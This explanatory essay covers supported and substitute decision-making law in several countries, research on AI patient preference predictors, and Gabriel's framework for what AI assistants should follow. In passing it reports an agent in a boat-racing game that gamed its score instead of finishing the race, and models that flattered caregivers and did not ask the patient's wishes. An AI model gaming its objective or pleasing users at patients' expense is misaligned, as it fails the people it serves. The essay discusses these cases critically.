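A supporter like Ruth's needs a way to help her without ending up deciding for her, and her bank needs to know whether he has any authority. The disability convention left both matters to national law. Ireland, Colombia, Germany and at least eighteen American states have since passed laws on supported decision-making, but the laws differ on what should happen when support is not enough.

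### What a supporter does

Suppose that Tom, an invented man with a learning disability, lives with his parents, and a housing association offers him a room in a shared flat. He asks his cousin Anna to help him decide. Before they start, Anna has to work out which parts of the decision Tom needs help with, how he takes in information best, and how the two of them will work together, as *Perspectives on the essential skills of healthcare decision making* recommends. They then go through four steps:

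1. **Explaining the options.** Anna takes Tom to see the flat and tells him in short sentences what would change if he moved. She treats staying at home as a real option and looks for other places nobody has mentioned.
2. **Comparing them.** Tom says he wants his own front door key and does not want a long bus ride to work. Anna puts a picture card on the table for each point and asks which ones he cares about most. If he wants her opinion, she gives it after he has given his.
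3. **Communicating the choice.** Tom tells the housing association himself, or Anna passes on what he said in his own words.
4. **Recording how he reached it.** Anna writes down which options Tom saw, who was in the room, what he said and whether he changed his mind.

*To be or not to be*, a guide from the Australian company My Plan Manager, includes the last step, but people often skip it. If Tom's parents later claim that Anna talked him into moving, her notes may be the only evidence of what happened.

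Someone who does not speak needs a supporter who can understand other signs of what they want. Advocates from Ireland's National Advocacy Service watch for these signs and ask friends, family and staff what they have noticed. Written guidance is often less adaptable. *Support for decision-making guidance in England* found that about a third of the documents it reviewed were for people with a particular condition, most often a learning disability, although many people who need support have more than one condition.

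### Undue influence

Anna could easily steer Tom's decision without lying to him. If she thinks his parents are exhausted, she might show him the flat when it looks its best and describe staying at home as a burden on everyone. Undue influence is pressure that replaces one person's decision with another's. A supporter has unusually good opportunities to exert it, because the person she supports trusts her and gets much of his information from her.

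Ireland's Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015, which came into force on April 26, 2023, places stricter safeguards on supporters with more formal power. Hayes Solicitors' *Assisted Decision Making (Capacity) Act 2015*, a law firm's guide, describes two kinds of supporter. A decision-making assistant helps someone understand, make and communicate decisions, while a co-decision-maker makes certain decisions jointly with the person. Co-decision-makers must register their agreement with a public body, the Decision Support Service, and report to it every year. The owner of a care home usually cannot be a resident's co-decision-maker, and anyone who uses coercion or undue influence to obtain such an agreement commits an offence. The service also investigates complaints about supporters. An independent review described the deadlines for complaints as too tight and recommended extending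 them, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Review of DSS notes digital 'challenges'* (2026).

The service's searchable registers cover co-decision-makers but not assistants. Anna could steer Tom just as effectively in either role, although leaving assistants out would make sense if influence depended on formal power.

These safeguards work best against theft and threats, which leave evidence. They would probably miss the carer in Skowron's example, who gradually talked a woman out of wanting independence, because the woman would have no complaint to make. An outsider with no stake in the result might do more by asking Tom again without Anna in the room and checking Anna's notes to see whether she showed him only one flat. Ruth's supporter also needs such an outsider.

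Support can become coercive even when the supporter has no selfish motive. Bartlett (2020), in *At the Interface Between Paradigms*, notes that English law has been used to make a person with a learning disability complete relationship training before having sex. The training may well increase the person's independence, but it is also a form of control because the person cannot refuse it.

Courts often encounter undue influence in family disputes. The Irish Times' *Judge appoints independent decision makers instead of siblings* (2024) describes a woman with dementia whose family argued that they were best placed to promote her wishes. Ireland's health service thought their conduct suggested otherwise and was worried about the transparency of her assets. The judge appointed independent decision-makers, who had no stake in her property but did not know her as a sibling would.

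### Who decides when support fails

The Irish Act still allows substitute decision-making. If someone lacks capacity even with support, a court can appoint a decision-making representative, who must give effect to the person's past and present will and preferences as far as practicable, and must also act for the person's benefit. A co-decision-maker has a narrower power and must accept the person's wishes unless serious harm to that person or someone else is reasonably foreseeable.

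Colombia went much further with Law 1996 of 2019, which abolished guardianship for disabled adults and presumes that they all have legal capacity. People can appoint supporters by formal agreement, or a judge can assign them. A supporter may act as the person's representative with the person's express authorization. Without it, the supporter needs a judge's permission and must show both that the person cannot express any will or preference by any means and that the proposed act reflects the best interpretation of what the person wants.

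Germany reformed its system on January 1, 2023, but kept the *Betreuer*, a court-appointed legal representative. He must first help the person manage her own affairs, and may represent her only where necessary. He must follow her wishes unless this would seriously endanger her or her property and her illness or disability prevents her from recognizing the danger or acting on that knowledge. He may also decline a wish that makes unreasonable demands on him. The exception for danger is in effect a capacity test, since it does not apply to someone who understands the risk and accepts it.

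In the United States, Texas passed the first state law on supported decision-making agreements in 2015. Under that law, a supporter may explain, advise and communicate, but may not decide for the person. The agreement ends if state officials find that the supporter has abused, neglected or exploited the person. Guardianship is still available, so a relative who thinks support has failed can ask a court to appoint a guardian.

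| Law | Who can act if support fails | Can that person go against a wish the person expresses? |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 2015 Act | A representative whom a court appoints | Yes, if following it is not practicable |
| Colombia, Law 1996 | A supporter, with a judge's permission | No |
| Germany, 2023 reform | A *Betreuer* whom a court appoints | Yes, mainly to prevent serious danger that the person cannot recognize or act on |
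| Texas, 2015 law | A guardian, if a court appoints one | Yes |

Only the Colombian law comes close to what the UN committee demands, and Ruth's case shows a difficulty with it. If she keeps saying yes to both the charity and the garden, she is expressing wishes, so nobody qualifies to choose between them for her. Where the 300 a month goes may then depend on whether her bank pays the charity automatically. In Ireland or Germany, someone could make the decision openly and be held accountable for it.

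The American approach can still end a guardianship. Jenny Hatch, a Virginia woman with Down syndrome, said that under guardianship she had to live in a group home, lost her phone and laptop, and could not see her friends. In 2013 she won her case and moved in with friends, although the judge first made two of them her guardians for a year to prepare for supported decision-making.

### Ireland's first three years

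Hayes Solicitors report that the Decision Support Service had registered 7,823 arrangements by the end of January 2026. Of these, 5,422 were enduring powers of attorney, which people make while they have capacity in case they lose it. Another 2,014 were representation orders, in which a court lets someone else decide. Only 202 were assistance agreements and 185 were co-decision agreements, so there were about five representation orders for every agreement to support someone. The true imbalance must be smaller, because these figures exclude informal support, such as a sister helping her brother without signing anything.

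The Act also requires courts to discharge every adult from wardship, the old system under which a court took over the affairs of someone it found to lack capacity. Courts had discharged 326 wards by the same date. They declared that 35 had capacity and another 31 had it with a co-decision-maker's help. They appointed representatives for the remaining 260 (80 percent), though many wards have very severe impairments. The Irish Times' *Mother distressed that new law requires disabled son's discharge from wardship* (2026) describes a young man who needs two carers at all times. Nobody disputed that he lacked capacity to decide about his welfare or his money. The judge made his mother his representative and ordered a review of his capacity after three years. The reform changed who makes his decisions and the standard that person must follow, and it gave his mother more work.

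Many families feared the move out of wardship. According to The Irish Times' *Fears over management of €1.7bn fund linked to slow exit from wardship* (2026), some were "terrified" of managing large sums that courts had looked after for years. The National Disability Authority, a state advisory body, studied 27 wards, five of whom had completed their discharge. People who left without formal supports were enthusiastic about making their own decisions, but with so few discharged participants, this is weak evidence of how others will fare. Almost 1,500 adults were still wards in January. According to Mondaq's *Assisted Decision-Making*, Parliament let judges extend the April 2026 deadline in individual cases, to October 25, 2027, at the latest.

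The lighter forms of support depend on having somebody trustworthy to ask. A person who has nobody may end up with a representative from a panel of strangers, even if a good friend's help would have been enough for her to decide. Independent advocates can fill part of this gap, though an advocate who comes to help with a housing dispute cannot easily replace a friend of twenty years. The National Advocacy Service's advocates work particularly with people who have few other supports. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that they handled 1,933 cases that year and that 235 people were still waiting for an advocate at the end of it.

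In October 2026 the Irish Supreme Court ruled on the case of Ava, a woman with schizophrenia, autism and a learning disability. A High Court judge had discharged her from wardship and appointed a decision-making representative from the panel. Her half-sister objected that the same solicitor had acted for Ava and for the official responsible for her as a ward. She also objected that he had asked for a panel representative although Ava wanted her father to represent her. The Supreme Court held that the High Court had misapplied the Act and sent the case back for another hearing, according to Irish Legal News' *Supreme Court: Application to appoint decision-making representative to be re-heard*. Ms Justice Hyland found no inherent defect in representation itself.

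If the half-sister was right about Ava's wishes, Ava had asked for her father and was nearly given a stranger, under a law based on will and preferences. Donnelly and Gleeson (2024) found that Irish judges were trying to hear the person's own voice, but Donnelly and Gleeson also called for more resources, including better access to independent advocates.

In August 2026, Ireland's government told the UN committee that it would keep its reservation to the convention and continue to allow substitute decisions where "necessary", as The Irish Times reported in *Ireland will retain substitute decision-making for disabled people when 'necessary', UN told* (2026).

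### Does support improve people's lives?

The largest body of evidence comes from mental health care, and much of it concerns shared decision-making, in which a patient and a clinician choose a treatment together. A supporter in Anna's position does not share in making the decision, so results for shared decision-making do not automatically apply to supported decision-making. *Supported Decision‐Making Interventions in Mental Healthcare* (Francis, Hazelton and Wilson, 2024) reviewed 140 articles on both, covering any arrangement in which a person or a digital tool helped patients participate more in planning their treatment. The interventions and measures varied too much to combine the results into one estimate.

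The findings on depression show why comparison groups are important. Three studies compared patients before and after they received this help, and all three found significant improvement. Six others compared patients who received it with patients who had the usual treatment, and none found a significant difference. In three of those six, both groups got better. Patients in the studies without a comparison group might therefore have improved without the help.

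Results for other outcomes were mixed. Quality of life was better with support in only one of seven controlled studies, but measures of recovery were better in three of five, and patients' sense of empowerment in two of three. Suicidal thoughts declined significantly in the three studies that tested for this, but only one of them had a comparison group. Francis and colleagues call the evidence favorable for some outcomes and preliminary for others, which is fair, though several trials were small or did not deliver the intervention as planned.

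Results from randomized trials alone are less encouraging. A Cochrane review covered 15 trials of shared decision-making among adults with severe mental illness. According to a summary of the review by POCN, a website for clinicians, patients may report feeling more involved right after a consultation, but the effects on symptoms, recovery and longer-term involvement are uncertain. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Efficacy and Practice*, add that improvements in trials often fade once the structured support ends.

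These studies cannot show whether an agreement like Tom and Anna's works. Penzenstadler, Molodynski and Khazaal found only 11 articles to review for *Supported decision making for people with mental health disorders in clinical practice* (2019), and few of them described a clinical model that fitted the theory well. The main difficulties arose in crises, when other people could not tell what a patient wanted or the patient's wishes seemed contradictory. *Priorities for supported decision‐making with persons with dementia identified by lived experts* (Sussman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) drew on only two focus groups, one of three people with dementia and one of eight family members. Such a study can suggest what good support should include, but it cannot measure whether support changes anyone's decisions or protects them from harm.

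Defenders of the convention can reply that support should not be judged by whether it reduces symptoms, just as the right to vote does not depend on whether voting makes people less depressed. If adults have a right to make their own decisions, support is worthwhile when it enables them to do so, even if their health stays the same. But then it matters more whether the decisions really are their own, and a quality-of-life questionnaire cannot show whether a supporter steered someone towards a particular choice. An evaluation would have to compare what people choose with different supporters, or with the options in a different order.

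### What English law would have to change

English law is closer to the convention than it may appear. Bartlett points out that nobody in England can lose legal capacity in advance for whole areas of life. Even if a court has appointed someone to manage a woman's money, that person may not make a decision she is capable of making herself. The Mental Capacity Act also requires people to take all practicable steps to help someone decide before they conclude that she cannot.

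The capacity test and the decision-maker's power to override a person's wishes in her best interests are central features, and both would still have to go. Bartlett suggests replacing the best-interests decision-maker with an agent in the ordinary legal sense, someone who acts on another's instructions. If a woman wants to live near her sister, her agent would find a flat, negotiate the rent and arrange the move. Banks and landlords already know how to deal with agents. The Care Act 2014 sets a precedent for offering help without a finding of incapacity, since it gives people a right to an advocate in care planning if they would have substantial difficulty taking part.

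An agent needs instructions, however, so this model works best for people who can say what they want but cannot arrange it alone. It is much less useful to Ruth, or to a man who has never been able to communicate a view about where he lives. Bartlett also accepts that some people would make unfortunate decisions that the present law prevents. He adds that nobody knows how many bad decisions substitutes make now, so it is impossible to say whether the total number of bad decisions would rise.

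The changes would affect much more than the Mental Capacity Act. A man who goes on a spending spree during a manic episode can escape a contract if he lacked capacity and the seller knew or should have known it. A law that ignored disability would remove that protection, and consumer law would not replace it, because it generally does not require prices to be fair. Parliament could restrict exploitative loans for everyone, which would also help poor people without disabilities, but lenders would resist. In criminal law, abolishing the rules on insanity and unfitness to stand trial could send more disabled people to prison, though the existing rules can also harm them by leading to long detention in a secure hospital.

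In 2017 the Law Commission recommended that decision-makers give particular weight to a person's wishes and feelings, and that ministers have the power to set up a formal scheme for supporters. Parliament included neither of these modest proposals in its 2019 act amending the Mental Capacity Act. A new duty would not be enough without money and training. In 2014 a House of Lords committee praised the "empowering ethos" of the Mental Capacity Act but found that people were not benefiting from it.

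## 2007 to 2026: software that predicts what a patient would choose

Supporters cannot help an unconscious patient decide, so someone has to work out what she would have wanted. In experiments, surrogates get this wrong about a third of the time. In 2007, Shalowitz and colleagues showed that a simple rule could be as accurate as surrogates. Researchers have since tried to build preference predictors, software that estimates what an incapacitated patient would choose. Most of these researchers want the software to advise surrogates and doctors, who would still make the decision.

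### Learning from other people or from the patient

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) uses the case of S, a 26-year-old woman, to compare two designs for software that predicts a patient's choice. Her heart stopped, and although doctors saved her life, lack of oxygen severely damaged her brain. Six months later she is in a vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no written instructions about treatment, and her husband and her parents have very different views on what she would choose.

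Annette Rid and David Wendler, bioethicists at the US National Institutes of Health, set out a population predictor in 2014. It relies on the choices of people who resemble the patient:

1. Researchers survey a large, representative sample of the public. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Rid and Wendler wanted to record people's demographic details, health, attitudes, values and relevant experiences, along with the treatment they would want in various imaginary situations.
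2. A statistical model works out how these characteristics correlate with people's choices.
3. When a patient loses capacity, someone enters her characteristics, and the model estimates how likely she is to want a particular treatment.

Suppose 70 percent of the surveyed women who resemble S would refuse tube feeding in her condition (the figure is invented). The software would predict with 70 percent confidence that S would refuse. It would predict the same for the other 30 percent, because it has no information that distinguishes them from the majority.

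Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, proposed a personalized predictor to deal with this. They would start with a large language model, software trained on an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next. They would then fine-tune it, or train it further, on a smaller collection of text by or about the patient. This could include her emails, blog posts and health records, transcripts of conversations with her doctors, and questionnaires about treatment. She could also play a game that repeatedly makes her choose between options with different advantages. After she loses capacity, her relatives could add what they know.

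The developers could give some material more influence by training the model on it more often, so that a medical questionnaire counts for more than her shopping history. The model would estimate which treatments she would want, how certain she would be, and how she would want others to decide, including how much say her family should have. For S, it might predict that she would want tube feeding to continue, even if most similar women would not.

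*Patient preference predictors revisited* (Ferrario et al., 2025) describes the proposals that followed as a "race for Px", a competition to build ever more personalized predictors.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), who designed the personalized predictor, answered their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. They clarified that the predictor should find the treatment that best fits a patient's deeper values, even if she would have chosen something else. For example, if a man refused intravenous drugs only because he had a morbid fear of needles, they do not think doctors should withhold such drugs once he has lost capacity.

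This is close to Szmukler's distinction between a settled will and a passing preference, and it makes the predictor harder to test. Researchers test predictors against the choices people say they would make, so software that correctly discounted the man's fear of needles would count as wrong.

### How much better than a guess?

In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke, Schopp and colleagues tested three models that predict whether a person would want resuscitation after a cardiac arrest, using data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of older people. One model used demographic data, another used data that hospitals probably have in their records, and a third used richer information about the person's preferences. The researchers repeatedly trained each model on four fifths of the sample and tested it on the remaining fifth. The highest accuracy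 was 70.6 percent, and all three models predicted more accurately than the participants' partners.

How good that figure is depends on how many people want resuscitation. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023), in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, used the same survey program in 2019 and 2020 and found that 65.2 percent of 1,469 Swiss adults aged 58 or older wanted it. If Starke's sample was similar, software that predicted "yes" for everyone would have been right about 65 percent of the time. The best model would then have been right about five percentage points more often, avoiding roughly one in six of the errors. Hospitals normally resuscitate patients who have left no instructions, so predicting "yes" for everyone is close to what they already do.

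The survey answers also reflect overestimates of how often people survive resuscitation. Meier and colleagues asked how likely a 70-year-old is to survive and leave the hospital after being resuscitated outside one. The true rate in Switzerland is below 8 percent, but only 9.3 percent of respondents chose the lowest option, 0 to 25 percent. Those who did were about 18 percentage points more likely to refuse resuscitation than others of similar age, health and background. In earlier studies, most people declined it after learning the odds. A model could therefore predict every survey answer correctly and still recommend resuscitation for many people who would refuse it if they understood the odds. A doctor would explain the odds to a patient with capacity before asking for a decision.

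Average accuracy is also the wrong measure for some decisions. By the same reasoning as in *Cruzan*, a hospital that considers wrongly stopping treatment three times as bad as wrongly continuing it should stop only if it is more than 75 percent sure that the patient would refuse treatment. It would need to know how many patients the predictor places above that threshold and whether the predictor's probabilities are accurate, meaning that about 80 percent of the patients given an 80 percent chance of refusing really would refuse. A model could be right 70 percent of the time overall and still rarely give a probability high enough to justify stopping treatment.

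### Can a language model learn one person's preferences?

Starke's models were statistical and did not use a language model fine-tuned on anyone's writing. More direct evidence on language models comes from research in which they see some of a person's choices and predict others. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng and colleagues report that GPT-4 was right 70.5 percent of the time. In another of their experiments, its accuracy was 53 percent after five sample questions and 64 percent after ten, and then leveled off.

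An apparently earlier version of this work, Gonzalez, Reed and Ozdemir's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, used 50 synthetic patients based on real people's choices about cancer care. Each patient chose 48 times between two treatments that differed in survival, health limitations and cost, so random guessing would have been right half the time. In a later poster, *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues say that accuracy of about 70 percent applies to average choices when people's preferences are similar. They consider it unclear whether models can capture differences between individuals, as a personalized predictor must.

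*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that language models can predict what a patient would choose, though it concerns decisions about which patient should receive a kidney. Showing the models 20 of a person's decisions hardly improved their predictions of that person's other decisions. A small neural network trained on the same 20 examples was right 82 percent of the time, so the examples contained enough information about the person, but the language models did not use it well.

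Earp and colleagues are more optimistic, partly because of an experiment by Park and colleagues at Stanford and Google DeepMind. Park's team interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each and gave the interviews to language models, which then answered a social survey as if they were those people. Earp and colleagues suggest that a model with about 85 percent accuracy on medical questions would do much better than most surrogates.

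But the 85 percent is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeats 80 percent of her answers, a model that scores 85 percent matches 0.85 × 0.80 = 68 percent of her answers, which is the usual figure for surrogates. Surrogates' scores are not adjusted for consistency, so they are not comparable with the 85 percent.

### A small study with a high score

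In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) invited 15 people in Singapore, all aged 40 or older, to train a prototype as their proxy. Six of them could not name anyone they would trust with the role. The participants entered their preferences, and the prototype, built on GPT-4o, decided about resuscitation in five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives who disagreed. The participants and the prototype agreed on 65 of 75 decisions (86.7 percent).

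This shows that a language model can often apply preferences that someone has just explained to it, but a predictor for S would have to work from whatever she wrote before her illness. The scenarios may also have been fairly easy. Someone who knew nothing about the participants might have agreed with most of them by choosing resuscitation in the two scenarios with a better prognosis and refusing it in the other three.

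The sample is also very small. If all 75 decisions were independent, the plausible range for the true rate of agreement would be about 77 to 93 percent. But each participant made five decisions, which are probably related, and that makes the real range wider. Fifteen people, most with a university degree, are also too few to show whether the program would work for people of different ages, religions or cultures.

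Some participants imagined the program helping them work out and explain their wishes, or simulating hard decisions to prepare them. Others wanted it to defend their wishes in a family dispute, or even to act as their proxy, with a human approving its decisions.

### Other people's values

Using a population predictor would mean deciding S's case partly by what other women want. S. D. John, a critic of this approach, argued that decisions for a patient should rest on reasons and values that she would have taken into account. On the strongest version of this view, even a correct prediction does not respect S's autonomy if it is based on facts about other people.

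*Paediatric Preference Prediction*, which considers extending the idea to children, divides substituted judgment into a question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others ought to decide the same way. A predictor can help only with the question, so greater accuracy will not persuade someone who thinks that a hypothetical choice has no authority.

A personalized predictor does use information about S, but critics doubt that this is enough. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who also worked on the Swiss test, argued in 2024 that respecting her autonomy requires understanding her reasons, as someone who has shared her life might. Earp and colleagues reply that it is useful to know that a grandfather would refuse treatment if he were in a coma with less than a 25 percent chance of full recovery, even without knowing why. They add that surrogates are so often wrong about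 what patients would choose that few can understand patients' reasons in this way.

The reply works if the prediction is only evidence of what he wanted, but a prediction is still not his choice. His permission would make a larger difference. If S had asked her doctors to use a predictor, they would be carrying out a choice she made, even if the software relied entirely on other people's data. If her husband uploads her emails without her agreement, the prediction is more personal but has less of her authority behind it.

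A personalized predictor might also use other people's values without anyone noticing. Starke and Jox worried that it could fall back on the views most common in the language model's original training text. Earp and colleagues answer that this depends on how developers fine-tune the model, and that only experiments can settle the question. In *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025), language models imitated people answering a survey about trust in the health care system, and their answers clustered around the middle much more than the real ones did. A predictor with this tendency would do worst for patients with strong or unusual views, who have the most to lose when others assume they want what most people want.

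### Unstable answers and biased records

Sharadin, another critic, points out that politeness or word choice in a question can substantially affect a language model's answer. S's husband and parents might then get opposite predictions because they phrased the question differently. Earp and colleagues concede that this is a problem, but note that framing affects people too. They suggest combining the answers to several versions of a question, and letting users choose only from prompts that developers have tested.

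Combining a model's answers to different wordings of a question would help most if the software also reported how much those answers varied. If half of fifty reasonable wordings produce a yes and half produce a no, an average would hide that the answer depends on the wording. Developers can measure this variation before a hospital relies on the software, which is much harder to do with a relative's answers. Consistent answers don't show that a model is accurate, though, because it can give the same wrong answer to all fifty wordings.

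The data may also be misleading. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that medical records reflect the views of institutions and often leave out what marginalized patients want. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of long-standing mistrust and partly because of cultural differences in what people want at the end of life. A model trained on these orders could not distinguish a patient who values every additional day from one who fears that doctors will abandon her.

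A model based on one patient's own data should do better, as that paper acknowledges, but it has almost nothing to learn from if she seldom sees a doctor and writes little online. Her posts may also be a poor guide, since many people present a flattering version of themselves on social media. Earp and colleagues reply that people also try to make a good impression when they talk to doctors about future care. They prefer to combine several kinds of data, with the patient's consent where possible, and to respect any request not to use her posts. They also suggest running the software on a hospital's own computers to protect her privacy.

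### Would families simply obey?

A numerical prediction could strongly influence a frightened family. If the software gave an 80 percent chance that S would refuse tube feeding, her parents might feel they had to prove it wrong, even if they had good reasons for disagreeing. Doctors might also start asking relatives to justify any decision that goes against the prediction.

Earp and colleagues would make the software optional, unless the patient was known to want it, and would counsel families about how it works. Humans would remain responsible for the decision. They also think disagreement could help, because a surrogate who has to explain why she rejects a prediction may notice that she is following her own wishes instead of the patient's. An anonymous reviewer of their paper doubted that the software would remain optional in practice, since surrogates could feel obliged to use it, especially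 if staff were upset by decisions that seemed to go against the patient's preferences. Earp and colleagues accept this risk and recommend small, closely monitored trials that ask people whether they felt pressure to defer.

Hospitals would still have to decide how freely relatives may reject a prediction, whatever such trials found. The more freely they may reject it, the less a more accurate predictor improves the outcome. But if hospitals push relatives to accept it, they lose knowledge that only the family has, such as S's recent change of mind about living with a disability.

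### No way to ask the patient

Nobody can ask an incapacitated patient whether a prediction of her choice is correct. If doctors withhold treatment and she dies, she can never confirm it. Even if she recovers, the illness may have changed her, so her answer may differ from the one she would have given before.

Earp and colleagues point out that every method of deciding for a patient has this problem, including asking the family. They propose testing the software on people with capacity, as in the experiments on surrogates, and comparing its results with the surrogates'. Where possible, they would also record people's preferences shortly before they lose capacity and again if they recover it.

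This is a fair defense of testing predictors in the same way as surrogates. But a surrogate's mistake affects one patient, while a hospital that uses one predictor for everybody could repeat the same mistake thousands of times, and nobody would notice if the patients affected could not speak. Researchers would therefore have to check the errors among particular groups, such as religious minorities, as well as the average.

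People can also check a prediction while they still have capacity. Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggested using the predictor to draft an advance directive that the person could correct and approve. This would remove much of the difficulty, because the signed directive would record the person's own decision. If the software wrongly predicted that S would refuse tube feeding, she could correct the draft before signing it.

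Mertes, another critic, thinks it would be simpler to help people write ordinary directives. Earp and colleagues answer that decades of campaigns have persuaded too few people to write them, and that directives have not clearly led to care that better matches patients' goals. A draft by the software might persuade more people to finish a directive, though nobody has shown this yet. Asking about situations the person had not thought of would also help. But the draft could also influence the person's choices, since people are often inclined to accept a plausible draft.

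### Finding what the patient said

A personalized predictor turns thousands of a patient's messages into one answer, and the family can no longer see which messages mattered. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that this is a bad way to use the messages ("P4" is Earp and colleagues' abbreviation for their personalized predictor). If S once told a friend what she thought about life support, her family should read the message itself. If she never wrote anything relevant, the software has to rely on patterns from other people. It might learn that people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support. Even if this pattern led to the right answer, it would have nothing to do with S's values. The output could still sound like her, so her family might not realize that it was a guess.

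Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever instead. It would work in three steps:

1. The software converts each passage of the patient's writing into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists.
2. It looks for passages close in meaning to the decision at hand. A search about feeding tubes could find a remark about "being kept going by machines", although the words are different.
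3. It shows the family the patient's exact words with the date, source and context, sorted into those that support a treatment and those that oppose it.

The family and doctors then decide how much weight each passage deserves. They can see that S wrote one as a joke, ten years ago, or on the day her grandmother died. Fine-tuning loses much of this context. Earp and colleagues also want their predictor to give reasons for its answers. They imagine it citing a 1990 email in which a man said he would never want to live without being able to communicate. But a language model can invent such an email, so someone would still have to find the original.

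Marchegiani's argument works less well against a predictor that combines many weak clues. None of the 20 decisions in the kidney study was a statement of what a person would choose in the next case, but a small neural network could learn the pattern from them. Similarly, fifty passing remarks about independence might together reveal a great deal about S, even if none is decisive alone. A tired family reading all fifty could easily miss the pattern or notice only the remarks they agree with. Retrieval also involves some interpretation, because the software has to select which passages to show and classify which side each supports.

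For a decision about S, retrieval still seems the better starting point. Her husband and parents disagree about what she wanted, and a message she actually wrote would give them something to discuss, whereas a prediction might only support one side. They could have more confidence in a prediction if the software also found passages that supported it.

### Predictors for best interests

Weissglass and colleagues (2026) propose using predictors for best-interests decisions. This avoids much of the dispute about autonomy, because nobody has to claim that the software's prediction represents the patient's own decision. A surrogate can use the prediction as one piece of evidence about what would be good for the patient. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, a review of the arguments, treats the patient's preferences as central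 to both substituted judgment and best interests.

English law could accommodate such a tool fairly easily. Section 4 of the Mental Capacity Act already requires a decision-maker to consider a person's past wishes, values and beliefs, and a prediction could help identify them without determining the decision. In Singapore, where Sim and colleagues tested their prototype, doctors must consider a patient's best interests, and advance care plans do not bind them. A prediction there would also be non-binding evidence.

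Population data may even be more useful for judging best interests. If most people with a certain illness find a treatment unbearable, that is some evidence that it would be bad for S, whatever it shows about her autonomy. But what healthy people expect to find unbearable differs from what patients experience. A predictor of best interests would need data from people who have lived with the condition, and developers' surveys mostly ask people to imagine it.

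A personalized predictor trained on the letters and bank records of Ruth, the retired teacher with dementia, would probably predict that she would keep giving 300 a month to charity. That might accurately reflect what she wanted when she wrote the letters. But her afternoons in the garden began to matter to her after she had stopped writing, so the letters don't mention them. Earp and colleagues say that others should also ask about a patient's present attitudes, which may deserve consideration in their own right. A surrogate using the best interests standard would have to ask about them, and would have to weigh them against the letters without the software's help.

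### No sign of hospital use yet

Personalized predictors are still experimental. In 2026, Earp and colleagues had not finished or formally tested a detailed prototype. One of them, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors, Inc. *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page from the National University of Singapore's medical school, describes a proof-of-concept "patient co-pilot" that would show patients which of their values support each recommendation and where their answers conflict. Its evidence is the 86.7 percent agreement among Sim's 15 participants. Starke and colleagues also describe their models as a proof of concept. None of these groups reports that a hospital is using its predictor to make decisions about real patients.

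Doctors may be slow to adopt this software. Earp and colleagues cite a study of German anesthesiologists and internists, most of whom were hesitant about it. They worried that its predictions could not be explained and would not reflect what was particular about a patient, though they also thought it might save time and reduce bias.

Families can already ask a general-purpose AI assistant what to do, without waiting for hospitals to adopt prediction software. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026), language models often advised simulated caregivers without asking what the patient wanted.

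## 2020 to 2026: what AI assistants are told to serve, and how they behave

A preference predictor is used for one question about one patient, whereas general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude help with almost anything, and most of their users can speak for themselves. Developers still have to decide what an assistant should follow when a user's request, her deeper wishes and her welfare conflict. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) sets out six possible answers, most of which resemble a standard that surrogates already use.

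| What the AI system follows | Nearest surrogate standard | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions: what the user tells it to do | Advance directive | A directive is for a time when nobody can ask its author what she meant, but a user can usually correct a misreading |
| Expressed intentions: what she means by her instructions | Known wishes, read in context | Known wishes concern the patient's own life, while a user may ask for things that affect anybody |
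| Revealed preferences: what her behavior shows she prefers | The preferences in "will and preferences" | The UN standard also counts her will, and she must be able to correct the interpretation |
| Informed preferences: what she would want if she were rational and informed | Substituted judgment | Substituted judgment restores only her capacity, and people with capacity are often misinformed |
| Interests: what is objectively best for her | Best interests in the older sense | English law now counts her wishes and values as well |
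| Values: what is morally right, as she or her society defines it | None | A surrogate's task is to decide for one person, not to do what is right overall |

### Gabriel's objections to each answer

Hardly any researchers want a system that follows instructions literally. Gabriel mentions a program, trained to maximize its score in a boat-racing game, that kept circling to collect points and never finished the race. Following the user's intentions would avoid this kind of mistake. But those intentions can be harmful or misinformed, and a fast system may have to act before the user has formed any intention about the situation.

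An advantage of using revealed preferences is that there is plenty of data on how people behave, but many different sets of preferences can explain the same behavior. Ruth's forty years of payments to charity could mean that she was devoted to the cause or that she seldom thought about it. Behavior also provides little evidence about situations a person has rarely faced, such as emergencies. Gabriel adds that people sometimes want what harms them, and that those who have had few opportunities may learn to want very little. Skowron's example of the controlling carer shows how this can happen within one relationship.

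Despite these problems, developers relied heavily on preferences. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes systems that give users what their clicks suggest they want, although people can click on links they don't benefit from or care about.

Acting on a person's informed preferences would correct for her ignorance and bad reasoning, but Gabriel objects that a fully informed person may still want to harm herself or others. A simpler objection applies when the user is present. A surrogate for one of the Swiss adults who overestimated survival after resuscitation has to guess what he would have wanted if he had known the odds. An assistant talking to him can tell him the odds and ask again, so it has little excuse for acting on its own guess without telling him.

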